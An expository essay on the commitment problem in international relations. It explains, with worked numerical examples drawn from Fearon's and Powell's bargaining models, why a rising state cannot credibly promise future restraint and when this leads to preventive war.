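# The commitment problem: why a rising power cannot credibly promise future restraint

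## What is the commitment problem, and how does it differ from mistrust?

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states would both do better with a deal than with a war, but at least one of them will later have reason to break the deal and nobody can make it keep its word. The best-known case involves a rising state, which can expect its relative power to grow, and a declining rival. A state can rise through economic growth, an arms programme or a technological breakthrough. It may offer to hold back once it is strong. As Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to give this guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know that it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while its odds are still good.

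Levy's *Preventive War* reports that historians have found "better now than later" reasoning behind wars across nearly three millennia. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) recast this reasoning as a failure of bargaining, and most later work starts from his version.

### The puzzle of costly war

War kills people and wrecks property, so the two sides together have less to share after a war than before it. If they agreed in advance on roughly the division that fighting would produce, they could keep everything that fighting would have destroyed. This holds even when the winner gains more than it loses, because it would have gained still more by getting the same result without fighting. Fearon asks what stops states from striking that bargain. He accepts that some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer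 the losses, but he sets these causes aside. He wants to know whether war can break out between states whose leaders weigh the losses soberly and act for the state as a whole.

A small example shows how much room for agreement there usually is. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, perhaps a territory. The rising state, which is still the weaker of the two, would win a war with probability p = 0.3. War would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the prize, and the winner would take what remained. With the formulas that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses, the expected value of war is

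- for the rising state, p(1 − d) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- for the declining state, (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

These add up to 0.80, so peace would save the other 0.20. Any split that gives the declining state between 0.56 and 0.76, and so leaves the rising state between 0.24 and 0.44, is better for both than war. Political scientists call this set of settlements the bargaining range. For example, a split of 0.65 to 0.35 leaves the declining state 0.09 better off than war would, and the rising state 0.11 better off.

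The initial division of the prize makes no difference. Suppose the declining state controls 0.9 of the prize, and the rising state has 0.1 and would rather fight for an expected 0.24. The declining state can hand over another 0.14 and keep 0.76. That is 0.20 more than the 0.56 it would expect from war, a gain equal to what war would have destroyed. Powell concludes that, when both sides know all the facts, a satisfied state always prefers appeasing a dissatisfied one to fighting it, however large the concession. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that even a state certain to lose a war keeps some bargaining power, since it can still inflict losses on its opponent.

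In the example, both states expect to gain more from fighting than they lose, yet there is still a deal that both prefer to war. So a common explanation of war, that each side expects a net gain, is wrong.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception). The prize must also be divisible.

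### Why states miss the deal

Fearon gives two main reasons why a bargain can fail even though a bargaining range exists. One is private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it, and the other is the inability to commit.

A government knows more than its rivals about its own army and willingness to fight. If each state in the example believed, based on its private information, that it had a 0.7 chance of winning, each would insist on at least 0.56 of a prize worth 1, and no division could satisfy both. If they pooled what they knew, the range of acceptable divisions would reappear. But each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says.

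Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an illustration. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's far better intelligence service had given its army an accurate picture of Russian weaknesses and a workable plan for exploiting them. Japan could not use this information in the negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed mere announcements about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it.

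A third possible explanation for war is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this argument logically sound but gives it less weight, because most disputes involve several issues and states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. When leaders rule out such arrangements, Fearon suspects the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

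Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the prize in the example were indivisible, the two states could still hold a lottery that gave the rising state a 0.3 chance of winning it and the declining state a 0.7 chance. Their expected shares would be 0.3 and 0.7, which is better for both than the 0.24 and 0.56 they would get from war. So a deal exists even here, but the states have no assurance that the loser of the draw will give up the prize. Powell concludes that there are two explanations of war between rational states, not three. His argument seems right, and it gives commitment a larger place in the theory than Fearon did.

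### Sincere promises that nobody can believe

The commitment problem can arise even when neither state hides anything or lies. In Fearon's models of it, both states know the odds and costs of war and each other's aims, and those aims never change. Slantchev stresses that the state making the promise sincerely wants to bind itself, because a binding promise would spare it a war it would have to fight while weak. But by the time it has to keep the promise, the balance of power will have changed, and it will be able to get more than it agreed to accept. Both sides can foresee this when the promise is made.

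Sincerity is therefore different from credibility. Sincerity concerns what a government intends when it makes a promise, while credibility depends on whether keeping the promise will be in its interest later. Even an honest government cannot make a credible promise if it will gain from breaking it and nothing will stop it, whereas a cynical government can if it will gain from keeping it.

Most accounts of mistrust between states describe a different problem from the commitment problem. In the "security dilemma", one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe, and suspicion grows because neither can see the other's motives or be sure that they will last. Inspections, candid talks and a long record of restraint should ease that suspicion by providing better information. Such information does much less to solve a commitment problem, because the declining state already understands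 the rising state well.

Better information can even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before war broke out, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Britain had become more certain about its adversary and more willing to fight. Powell does not deny that uncertainty shaped much of the 1930s, and the case does not show that a commitment problem caused the war. But it is evidence against the idea that wars between rational states must come from misunderstanding.

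In practice the two problems overlap. Fearon grants that governments worry about each other's hidden motives and that these worries can make a commitment problem worse. He separates the two problems to see what the inability to commit can do by itself. Slantchev points out that private information leads to war when both sides are too optimistic about fighting now, whereas a commitment problem leads to war when one side is pessimistic about its future position.

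### The missing enforcer

Private parties face similar temptations and still sign contracts, because a court can enforce them. Powell gives the example of two firms that choose arbitration to save the cost of a lawsuit. The arbitration must be binding, because it is worth little if the losing firm can ignore the award or go to court anyway. States are always in that position, because no authority above them can enforce agreements between them. Scholars call this condition anarchy, though the term does not imply chaos.

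The idea that anarchy causes war is older than Fearon's article. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, had argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon considers this incomplete. The lack of an authority above states explains why they can use force, but not why they would fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. To explain that, one has to identify a particular situation in which a state would have reason to break the deal.

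A state may keep a promise without outside enforcement because cheating would end future cooperation that it values. Slantchev doubts that this helps much where force might settle a dispute for good, and Fearon explains why with a story about two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation restrains neither, however long they expect to live side by side, because whoever is betrayed first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

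### Preventive and preemptive war

The gunslingers' situation resembles preemptive war, in which a state strikes because it believes that an attack on it is imminent and that moving first brings an advantage. Suppose that striking first added 0.15 to either side's chance of victory in the example. A surprise attack would then be worth 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 to the rising state and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to the declining state. These add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole prize, so no division of it could remove the temptation for both. Fearon doubts that wars often start from this cause alone. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed strongly in the value of striking first, but they had already lived at peace for some time with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

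A preventive war is one that a state begins now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. It responds to a more distant danger than preemption does. Levy observes that a government that preempts does not want war but feels that it has no choice, while a government that acts preventively wants war in the short term because it fears a worse one in the long term. A government acting preventively may still prefer the other side to move first. On Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

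Governments have good reason to describe preventive attacks as preemptive, since international law is more tolerant of a response to an imminent attack. IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense* describes a dispute over how to classify the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026. The United States and Israel called them anticipatory self-defence. Critics replied that long-term strategic risks do not meet the traditional test, which requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The political scientist Stacie Goddard holds that Israeli leaders routinely describe their strikes as preemptive when many look more like preventive war, according to the news site Noon Post's coverage of the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

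### Why growth alone does not explain preventive war

Fearon argues that preventive war occurs because the rising state cannot commit to a lasting settlement. The usual explanation is that the declining state attacks because its rival is growing, but in his account growth alone is not enough. War is wasteful however the balance of power moves, so at every point there is some lasting settlement that both states would prefer to fighting. If the rising state could bind itself to such a settlement, its growth would do the declining state no harm.

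On this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, even if it expects no attack. Fearon cites the Gulf War of 1991. The worry was the leverage Iraq would gain from controlling the oil of Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia, not that it would go on to invade the United States.

Fearon reads part of the 1914 crisis the same way. Russia's military power was growing, and Germany and Austria-Hungary feared what it would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have wished to promise never to press so hard there that they endangered the Austro-Hungarian Empire. He thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Whatever its general intentions, a stronger Russia would be tempted to push further because Austria-Hungary would have to accept it.

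A similar difficulty arises when a concession would itself make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. One of Finland's main reasons for refusing was the belief that he would use the islands to press for more.

None of this makes the preventive motive a complete explanation of any particular war. Fearon says it is hard to argue that the motive produced the war of 1914, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, though it made them more willing to risk war. Levy can think of no war for which the motive was sufficient by itself. He also lists shifts of power that passed without a preventive war, including the United States overtaking Britain at the end of the nineteenth century and the Soviet Union and then China acquiring nuclear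 weapons. These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that growth alone brings war. They are easier to reconcile with Fearon's account, in which the outcome depends heavily on how far the balance of power moves. In the example, a large enough rise above 0.3 would leave the declining state with a smaller share in later years than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting today.

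## How does an expected rise in power undo a promise made today?

Whether a rise in power is large enough to undo a promise depends on how destructive a war would be and how much the rising state can hand over before it grows strong. The example so far divided one prize once, which left no room for a promise about later years. Powell's 2006 article adds those years, and its model uses simple arithmetic to show when such a promise fails.

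### A prize divided anew each period

In the model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. The prize might be the yearly revenue of a disputed province. Each year the states can agree on that year's division and carry it out immediately. They can also agree on divisions for later years, but either state can reopen the question when those years come, and no court will stop it.

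States care somewhat less about later shares than about present ones. The discount factor δ is the weight a state places on next year relative to this year. With δ = 0.95, a prize worth 1 has a present value of 0.95 if it arrives next year and about 0.90 if it arrives the year after. The whole stream of prizes from now on is then worth

B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 1/0.05 = 20.

Either state can go to war instead of bargaining. The winner eliminates the loser and takes every prize from then on, less the fraction d that the fighting destroys. Powell describes this as using power to "lock in" an expected share. In the model, war is the only way to make a division permanent.

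With the numbers used so far (p = 0.3 and d = 0.2), the expected value of a war today is

- for the rising state, p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) = 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8
- for the declining state, (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) = 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2

These are the earlier values of 0.24 and 0.56, multiplied by 20. They add up to 16, so peace saves 4.

Suppose the rising state proposes a permanent 60–40 split in the declining state's favour. The declining state would get 0.60 × 20 = 12 and the rising state 0.40 × 20 = 8. Each would get more than it would from war. If the balance of power never changed, the agreement would need no enforcer, because neither state could ever do better by fighting.

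### What the rising state can credibly offer

Suppose both states know that the rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 0.3 to 0.7 next year and stay there. From then on, the rising state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each year's prize by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.40. It probably will not have to fight for a larger share, because the declining state will be able to expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year from a war and will give way. The states can therefore remain at peace after the shift, but they will not keep the 60–40 split.

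The declining state can work all this out in advance. It will disregard any promise that would leave the rising state with less than 0.56 a year later on, which means that the most it can count on is 0.44. This year is different, since the states carry out this year's division at once and the rising state can give up the entire prize. Its best credible offer is therefore the whole prize today plus whatever it could not later take by force:

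1 + δ × (20 − 11.2) = 1 + 0.95 × 8.8 = 9.36.

The declining state expects 11.2 from fighting now. No believable offer reaches that figure, so it fights.

Even after giving up the whole of this year's prize, the rising state would value peace at 0.95 × 11.2 = 10.64, against 4.8 from a war today. War would leave it 5.84 worse off and the declining state only 1.84 better off. The rising state would willingly give up another 1.84 to prevent the war, but it has already handed over everything it has now, and the rest of its wealth lies in the future. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to a shortage of cash and notes that anything that increases what the weaker side can pay at once, such as borrowing or foreign aid, will ease the problem. But a loan would create its own commitment problem, because the lender would have to trust a state that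 was about to become much stronger.

Peace is possible if the rise is small enough. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to only 0.5, it can later expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year from war, the same as it gets from the 60–40 split, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement. The declining state gets 12 if both sides keep to the split from the start, or 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 8) = 12.4 if it also takes the whole of the first year's prize. Both are more than the 11.2 it can expect from fighting now.

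| | Chance rises to 0.7 | Chance rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's yearly value of war after the shift | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Most it can credibly leave the declining state each later year | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Declining state's best result from waiting | 9.36 | 12.4 |
| Declining state's expected result from fighting now | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The rising state makes the same promise in both columns, and may be equally sincere. Only the size of the expected rise differs.

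### The inefficiency condition

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let R₀ and D₀ be what the rising and declining states can expect from a war now, and R₁ what the rising state can expect from a war next period. The declining state is sure to fight if

D₀ > 1 + δ(B − R₁).

The right-hand side is the best credible offer. Since today's prize plus the discounted value of all later ones is simply the whole stream (1 + δB = B), the right-hand side equals B − δR₁. Moving δR₁ to the left and subtracting R₀ from both sides gives what Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

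δR₁ − R₀ > B − (R₀ + D₀).

Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising state can secure by force increases in one period by more than the surplus, which is the part of the stream of benefits that peace saves and war would destroy. In the example, the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4. A rise to 0.7 gives a shift of 10.64 − 4.8 = 5.84, which exceeds the surplus, while a rise to 0.5 gives 7.6 − 4.8 = 2.8, which is within it.

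*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) offers another reading that may be easier to grasp, in which the same inequality takes the form D₀ + δR₁ > B. Each state can insist on what it could win when it is strongest, which is today for the declining state and tomorrow for the rising one. With a rise to 0.7, these claims come to 11.2 + 10.64 = 21.84, but there is only 20 to divide, so no division can satisfy both.

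This also explains why an unequal balance of power does not cause war in the model as long as the balance does not change. Both claims then rest on the same odds, and because war destroys something, they always add up to less than the whole. Powell proves that the condition can never hold in an unchanging environment, however unequal the two sides are.

Putting the formulas for war into the condition turns it into

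δΔ(1 − d) − (1 − δ)p(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. For patient states, those with δ close to 1, the second term almost vanishes and the rule becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d, or equivalently Δ > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the critical rise is 0.25. Under the full formula with δ = 0.95, it is slightly higher, about 0.28, so the rising state's chance would have to exceed roughly 0.58 before war became certain.

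The simple rule does not depend on the starting chance p, so whether the rising state overtakes its rival makes no difference. In the example, a jump from 0.1 to 0.4 would lead to war even though the rising state would still be weaker.

The more destructive a war would be, the more a state's power must rise to undo its promise. If war destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize, an increase of little more than 0.05 in the rising state's chance of winning would be enough. If war destroyed half the prize, the increase would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A more destructive war makes the promise easier to believe because the declining state has less to gain by fighting now and the rising state can extract less by threatening to fight later.

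### Who sets the terms

Powell proves that when the inefficiency condition holds somewhere along every efficient path, no equilibrium is efficient, so war is certain. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the condition fails, a deal that would keep the peace may be available, but the states may still not reach it.

The outcome depends heavily on who makes the offers. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state proposes the division every year, so after the shift it concedes only what the rising state could get by fighting and keeps the rest. This is how it reaches 12.4 when the rising state's chance goes to 0.5. In the later chapter, Powell lets the rising state make the offers, and that state concedes only what its rival could get by fighting and keeps the surplus.

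Once the rising state's chance of winning reaches 0.5, the declining state could expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 from a war, and a rising state that dictated terms would leave it no more than that. To prevent an attack today, the rising state would have to concede the difference between the value of a war now and the discounted value of a war next year, which is 11.2 − 0.95 × 8 = 3.6. It has only this year's prize of 1 to give, so the declining state attacks. Under these assumptions, an increase of about 0.03 in the rising state's chance of winning would be enough to cause war.

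Powell makes the same point in an appendix to the 2006 article, using a related model in which power jumps when territory changes hands. A jump of any size can lead patient states to war when the state gaining power has all the bargaining power, but the jump must exceed d/(1 − d) when the other state has it. He reasons that a state with more bargaining power takes more of the surplus, which cushions it against a loss of strength.

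Patient states will fight over a rise of more than 0.25, no matter who makes the offers. For smaller rises, down to almost zero, whether they fight depends on how good a bargain the declining state expects to get once it is weaker, which the theory does not determine. A state that has just lost much of its military position seems unlikely to dictate terms, so the simple rule probably understates the danger more often than it overstates it.

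### One mechanism behind three kinds of war

Fearon described three commitment problems: preventive war, war caused by the advantage of striking first, and war over objects that are themselves sources of power. Powell worried that "commitment problem" would become a catch-all label if the inability to commit led to war in a different way in each case. He argues that large, rapid shifts in power drive all three problems.

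The connection is least obvious for first strikes, where neither state needs to be growing. In the earlier example, striking first added 0.15 to either side's chance of victory, and no division could remove the temptation to attack. Powell considers what happens if the declining state negotiates instead of attacking, which gives the rising state the opportunity to strike first. The rising state's chance of winning is 0.15 if it is caught by surprise and 0.45 if it launches the surprise attack, so the decision to negotiate shifts power by 0.30, more than the critical 0.25. If f is the advantage of striking first, the general condition for patient states is 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the preventive-war rule with 2f in place of Δ.

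A similar problem arises when states bargain over a source of power, such as the islands that Finland refused to cede in 1939, except that here the concession itself shifts the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. If each slice of territory adds only a little to the receiver's strength, as in a model from a 1996 manuscript by Fearon, the states can keep adjusting the border without fighting. They may fight if a single piece, such as a mountain pass or a river line, abruptly changes the military odds.

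In Powell's version, the ceding state sets the terms, and the jump again has to exceed d/(1 − d). Losing a single pass would have to raise the other side's chance of winning from 0.3 to more than 0.55. He considers jumps of that size less plausible than small ones. His argument unifies the three problems mathematically, but it also implies that the third may be a rare cause of war unless the state gaining territory has the stronger bargaining position.

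Powell also applies the mechanism, with some adjustment, to rival factions within one state, and his 2004 article finds it in several existing models of domestic conflict. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, an economic crisis gives a rich elite less to lose by overthrowing a government of the poor majority. The government would like to buy the elite off with years of low taxes. But good times will probably return, the danger of a coup will pass, and the government will then want to raise taxes again. The elite foresees this and strikes during the crisis. In Fearon's model of secessionist war, a temporarily weak government offers a region more control over its own affairs. The rebels expect the government to take that control back once it recovers, so they fight while it is weak.

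In each of these comparisons, one side has a temporary opportunity to use force, and the other cannot concede enough during that time to make up for what it is likely to take back afterwards. The argument requires these two conditions, but it does not require either side to be growing steadily richer or stronger.

Powell also describes a commitment problem between states that can arise even when the balance of power is constant. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a successful war removes that expense. If the states are very patient, at least one side prefers war when the fraction of resources that war destroys, d, is smaller than the fraction the two sides together spend on arms. With d = 0.2, combined military budgets of more than a fifth of all resources would be enough.

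Powell illustrates this with a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would push the country into war or some form of dictatorship. He added that the government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. A rising rival's promise of restraint would have eased this worry only if it also allowed the United States to spend less on arms.

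### How often does power shift that fast?

War becomes certain in the example only if the rising state's chance of victory increases by more than a quarter within one period. Powell doubts that ordinary economic growth produces so large a shift. In the 2004 article, he cites his earlier finding that different growth rates produced shifts too small to explain war through this mechanism. He adds that it is extremely hard to choose realistic values for such a simple model.

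His later chapter gives a further reason for doubt. A state partly chooses its military power, and if its economy falls behind, it can put a larger share of its resources into its armed forces. A sudden change in wealth may therefore produce a much smaller change in the odds of war. The models usually omit this response and treat the balance of power as given.

According to Powell, the balance of power can shift quickly when a major outside backer changes sides or withdraws. He cites work by Fearon and David Laitin, who drew 30 cases at random from the 139 civil wars that began after 1945. They found that changes in foreign support tended to accompany the end of a war, and that most of these changes were not caused by events in the war. This is evidence that outside support can alter the balance, but it concerns how wars end and is of limited use for explaining how they begin.

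The strongest statistical evidence that Powell cites comes from American state legislatures, where a bare majority brings large advantages and a few seats can shift power suddenly. Rui de Figueiredo's research supports the prediction that a party expecting to lose its majority will try to lock in its policies, for example by giving a friendly governor the power to veto individual spending items. Powell accepts that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak. International politics has no rule that turns a small change in strength into a complete change of control.

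### Slow shifts that add up

Krainin (2015) shows that the speed of a power shift matters less than the one-period rule suggests. He derives a condition under which relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war. He also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay.

Small steps can also have this effect. Suppose the rising state's chance still goes from 0.3 to 0.7, but in four yearly steps of 0.1. Each step is well below the critical 0.28, and Powell's one-period condition does not hold in any year. But the declining state can anticipate the whole shift. At best, it can expect the whole prize in each of the first four years and 0.44 a year after that. The first four prizes have a present value of about 3.71, and everything afterwards is worth 0.95⁴ × 8.8, or about 7.17. The total of 10.88 is less than the 11.2 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks, although it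 would have tolerated any one of the steps on its own.

The reasoning is the same as before, applied over n periods:

δⁿRₙ − R₀ > B − (R₀ + D₀).

Rₙ is what the rising state can expect from a war n periods from now. If it will certainly be able to claim that amount then, the declining state can never receive more than the remainder, whatever the two agree to in the meantime.

Speed still has some effect, because a distant loss counts for less. If the rise to 0.7 took five years instead of four, the declining state's best result from waiting would be about 11.33, just enough to make peace possible. But this depends heavily on patience and on how much of the prize war destroys. With δ = 0.99, the same rise could take 23 years, in steps of less than 0.02, and war would still be certain. With δ back at 0.95 but a war that destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize, the rise could take 13 years and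 war would still be certain.

As δ approaches 1, it no longer matters how long the rise takes. The condition is again Δ(1 − d) > d, but Δ is now the increase over the whole rise. The requirement that the rise be "large and rapid" then means that it must be large in total and not too slow given how patient the states are.

This version also fixes a problem with the one-period rule, whose result depends on how long a period is. If a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 over a year is divided into twelve monthly steps, each step may be too small to meet the one-period condition, even though the situation is the same. Looking ahead to the end of the shift gives the same answer whether the periods are months or years.

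Krainin's result also weakens Powell's doubt about economic growth. Growth may be too slow to move the military balance far in any one year, but it can continue for decades. Krainin presents his result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older school that associates major wars with long-term changes in the relative strength of great powers. The result does not show that growth has caused such wars. For growth to have done so, governments would have had to foresee the shift well in advance and give considerable weight to its distant consequences.

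Suppose both states know that the rising state's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.3 for ten years and then jump to 0.7. The declining state has no reason to attack at once, because its odds will be just as good in nine years, and each year of peace saves the 0.2 that war would destroy. In the meantime, the two can keep to a 60–40 split, which gives both more than fighting would. The declining state then attacks shortly before the jump. Until then, an observer would see both sides honouring a stable agreement, although the declining state never believed it would last.

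All these calculations assume that only war can prevent the rise. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) instead assume that the rising state chooses whether to build up its strength and must pay to do so. They find that under the conditions in which earlier models of conventional military shifts predict war, a "grand bargain" is also possible. The rising state does not build up its power, and the declining state's threat of war holds it to the agreement.

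## Are offers of restraint least credible when the expected lead is largest?

Promises of a generous share become less credible as the rising state's expected lead grows. In the running example, the state could credibly promise a 60–40 split when it expected a 0.5 chance of victory, but not when it expected 0.7. However, a promise can lose its credibility without causing a war, and a state with a very large lead sometimes has its own reasons to hold back.

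### The most a stronger state can promise

After the shift, the rising state will accept no less than it could get by fighting, which Powell writes as (p + Δ)(1 − d), where p + Δ is its later chance of winning. The most it can credibly leave its rival each year is the rest:

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

| Rising state's later chance of winning | Most it can credibly leave its rival if war destroys 20% | The same if war destroys 5% |
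|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The ceiling stays above zero as long as war would destroy part of the prize. If war would destroy a fifth of it, a state certain to win would do just as well by leaving its rival 0.20 in peace. A promise of 0.15 would therefore remain credible even if victory were certain, while a promise of 0.60 would fail once the state's later chance of winning passed 0.5. The rival may still get less than the ceiling. A dominant state that dictated terms would leave its rival only what the rival could expect to gain by fighting, which is 0.08 when the dominant state's chance of winning is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1.

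The damage from a later war is what matters here, and it may be much less than the damage from a war today. Two fairly equal states can do each other great damage, but a dominant state may beat a weak one with small losses. Monteiro (2013), a political scientist who studied the behaviour of sole great powers, judges that conflicts with minor powers cost the United States relatively little. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize today but only 5 per cent after the shift, when the rising state is certain to win. The declining state could then get at most 1 + 0.95 × (0.05 × 20) = 1.95 by waiting, compared with 11.2 from fighting now.

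A promise of restraint is more credible when the weaker state can retaliate. Monteiro argues in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that the Soviet Union hardly needed American assurances during the Cold War, because an unprovoked attack on it would have brought catastrophe on the United States. In the model, if the weaker side can still destroy half the prize, even a state certain of victory can credibly promise to leave that side half. A lead therefore reduces the credibility of a promise most when it also removes the rival's ability to inflict damage.

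### Why the usual enforcers weaken too

Even without a court, a state may keep a promise to preserve future cooperation. Breaking it may bring a gain G at once, but may also cost the state an amount L in every later period. Those losses begin next period, so their present value is

δL + δ²L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

The promise therefore holds only if

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × L.

With δ = 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so a loss of 1 per period deters a state from breaking its promise for any gain up to 9. With δ = 0.95, as in the running example, the multiplier is 19. Patient states can therefore, in principle, keep promises that are very tempting to break.

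A larger lead raises the gain from breaking a promise. Suppose the rising state has promised to accept 0.40 a year. If its chance of winning has risen to 0.7, it can insist on 0.56. The extra 0.16 a year has a present value of 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, so to hold the state to its word, others would have to be able to impose a loss of at least 3.2/19, or about 0.17 a year. If it is certain to win, the extra is 0.40 a year, with a present value of 8, and the loss would have to be about 0.42 a year, more than the entire share it agreed to accept.

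A larger lead also tends to reduce what the rising state loses by breaking its promise. The declining state can punish it by cutting off trade, arming, seeking allies or fighting, but each of these hurts less as the gap widens. Fearon's gunslinger example is the extreme case, because the victim is killed and cannot retaliate. Other states might punish the offender instead, but only if it still needs something from them.

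This second effect is less certain than the first. A leading state with a large economy may lose more than a small one if foreign markets close, and it may want allies in many places and value its reputation. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state which expects to make demands of others later has a reason to show that it will leave alone those who comply. If this reputation were valuable enough to the stronger state, they add, it could make an otherwise unenforceable agreement enforceable. In the formula, losing the reputation makes L large. A record of restraint that only revealed good intentions would do less, because knowing a state's intentions does not solve a commitment problem.

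The reputation argument holds only if the leader needs others to comply voluntarily. A state that expected to get its way even without their trust would lose little by being distrusted.

### Do people trust powerful states less?

Research on coercion, in which one state uses threats to make another give way, provides a partial test. A state that makes a threat must also promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making the threat more credible makes this promise less credible. A target that expects to be punished whether or not it complies has little reason to give in.

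Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of power directly in March 2018, with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. The researchers also varied China's record, saying either that it had kept a territorial agreement with Vietnam for five years or that it had pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

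Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge the American military presence later even if the United States gave way now. Chinese superiority lowered the credibility of China's assurance by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The two effects appeared independent, so the experiment provides no evidence that a good record stops adding credibility once a state becomes stronger.

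The result supports the claim, but the effect of power is small and the test differs from the model. The researchers varied which side was stronger at the time of the crisis, whereas a rising state makes its promise before it becomes strong. They also surveyed the public, not officials. Overall, Chinese superiority made respondents less willing to resist because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance, so a powerful state may get its way even when few people trust it.

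Weak states sometimes resist much stronger ones, and researchers disagree about why. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Todd Sechser argues that a weak state may resist to build a reputation for toughness and so discourage further demands. A strong state could offset this by asking for less or offering compensation, if it knew how much the weaker state's reputation was worth. Cebul and colleagues think the weak state resists simply because it expects more demands whatever it does, so giving way gains it nothing. Their explanation is closer to the commitment problem. It treats resistance as only preserving what the weaker state still has, whereas Sechser thinks resistance can improve the stronger state's later behaviour.

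### Present lead, expected lead and speed

The size of the expected lead determines the most that a state can credibly promise, but whether its rival attacks also depends on the rival's current strength. The table below compares four cases, all with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. It shows what the declining state would get from peace on the best terms the rising state could credibly offer it.

| Rising state's chance now | Its chance from next year | Declining state's best result from peace | Its expected result from fighting now |
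|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.92 | 14.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.32 | 11.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.32 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The jump from 0.1 to 0.4 still leads to war. The rising state can credibly leave its rival 0.68 a year, far more than in any of the other cases, but the rival is so strong today that even this is not enough. Levy makes the same point about real states, arguing that a limited shift can erode the stronger side's bargaining leverage and lead to military action without a complete reversal of power.

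When the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.7 to 0.9, its promises are much less generous, but peace is possible because the declining state can no longer expect much from war. When the chance is already 0.9 and will stay there, a promise of a 60–40 split is worthless, but the declining state has no reason to fight because it can expect 1.6 from war and get at least that much by accepting whatever the dominant state offers. The danger of war is therefore greatest before the shift, while the declining state can still act on its distrust.

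A slower rise also helps, and the larger the expected lead, the slower the rise has to be. For peace to be possible, a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.7 must take at least 5 years, a rise to 0.9 at least 10, and a rise to 1 at least 12. These minimums apply if the declining state gets the whole prize every year until the shift is over. If the rising state offered less, the rise would have to take longer.

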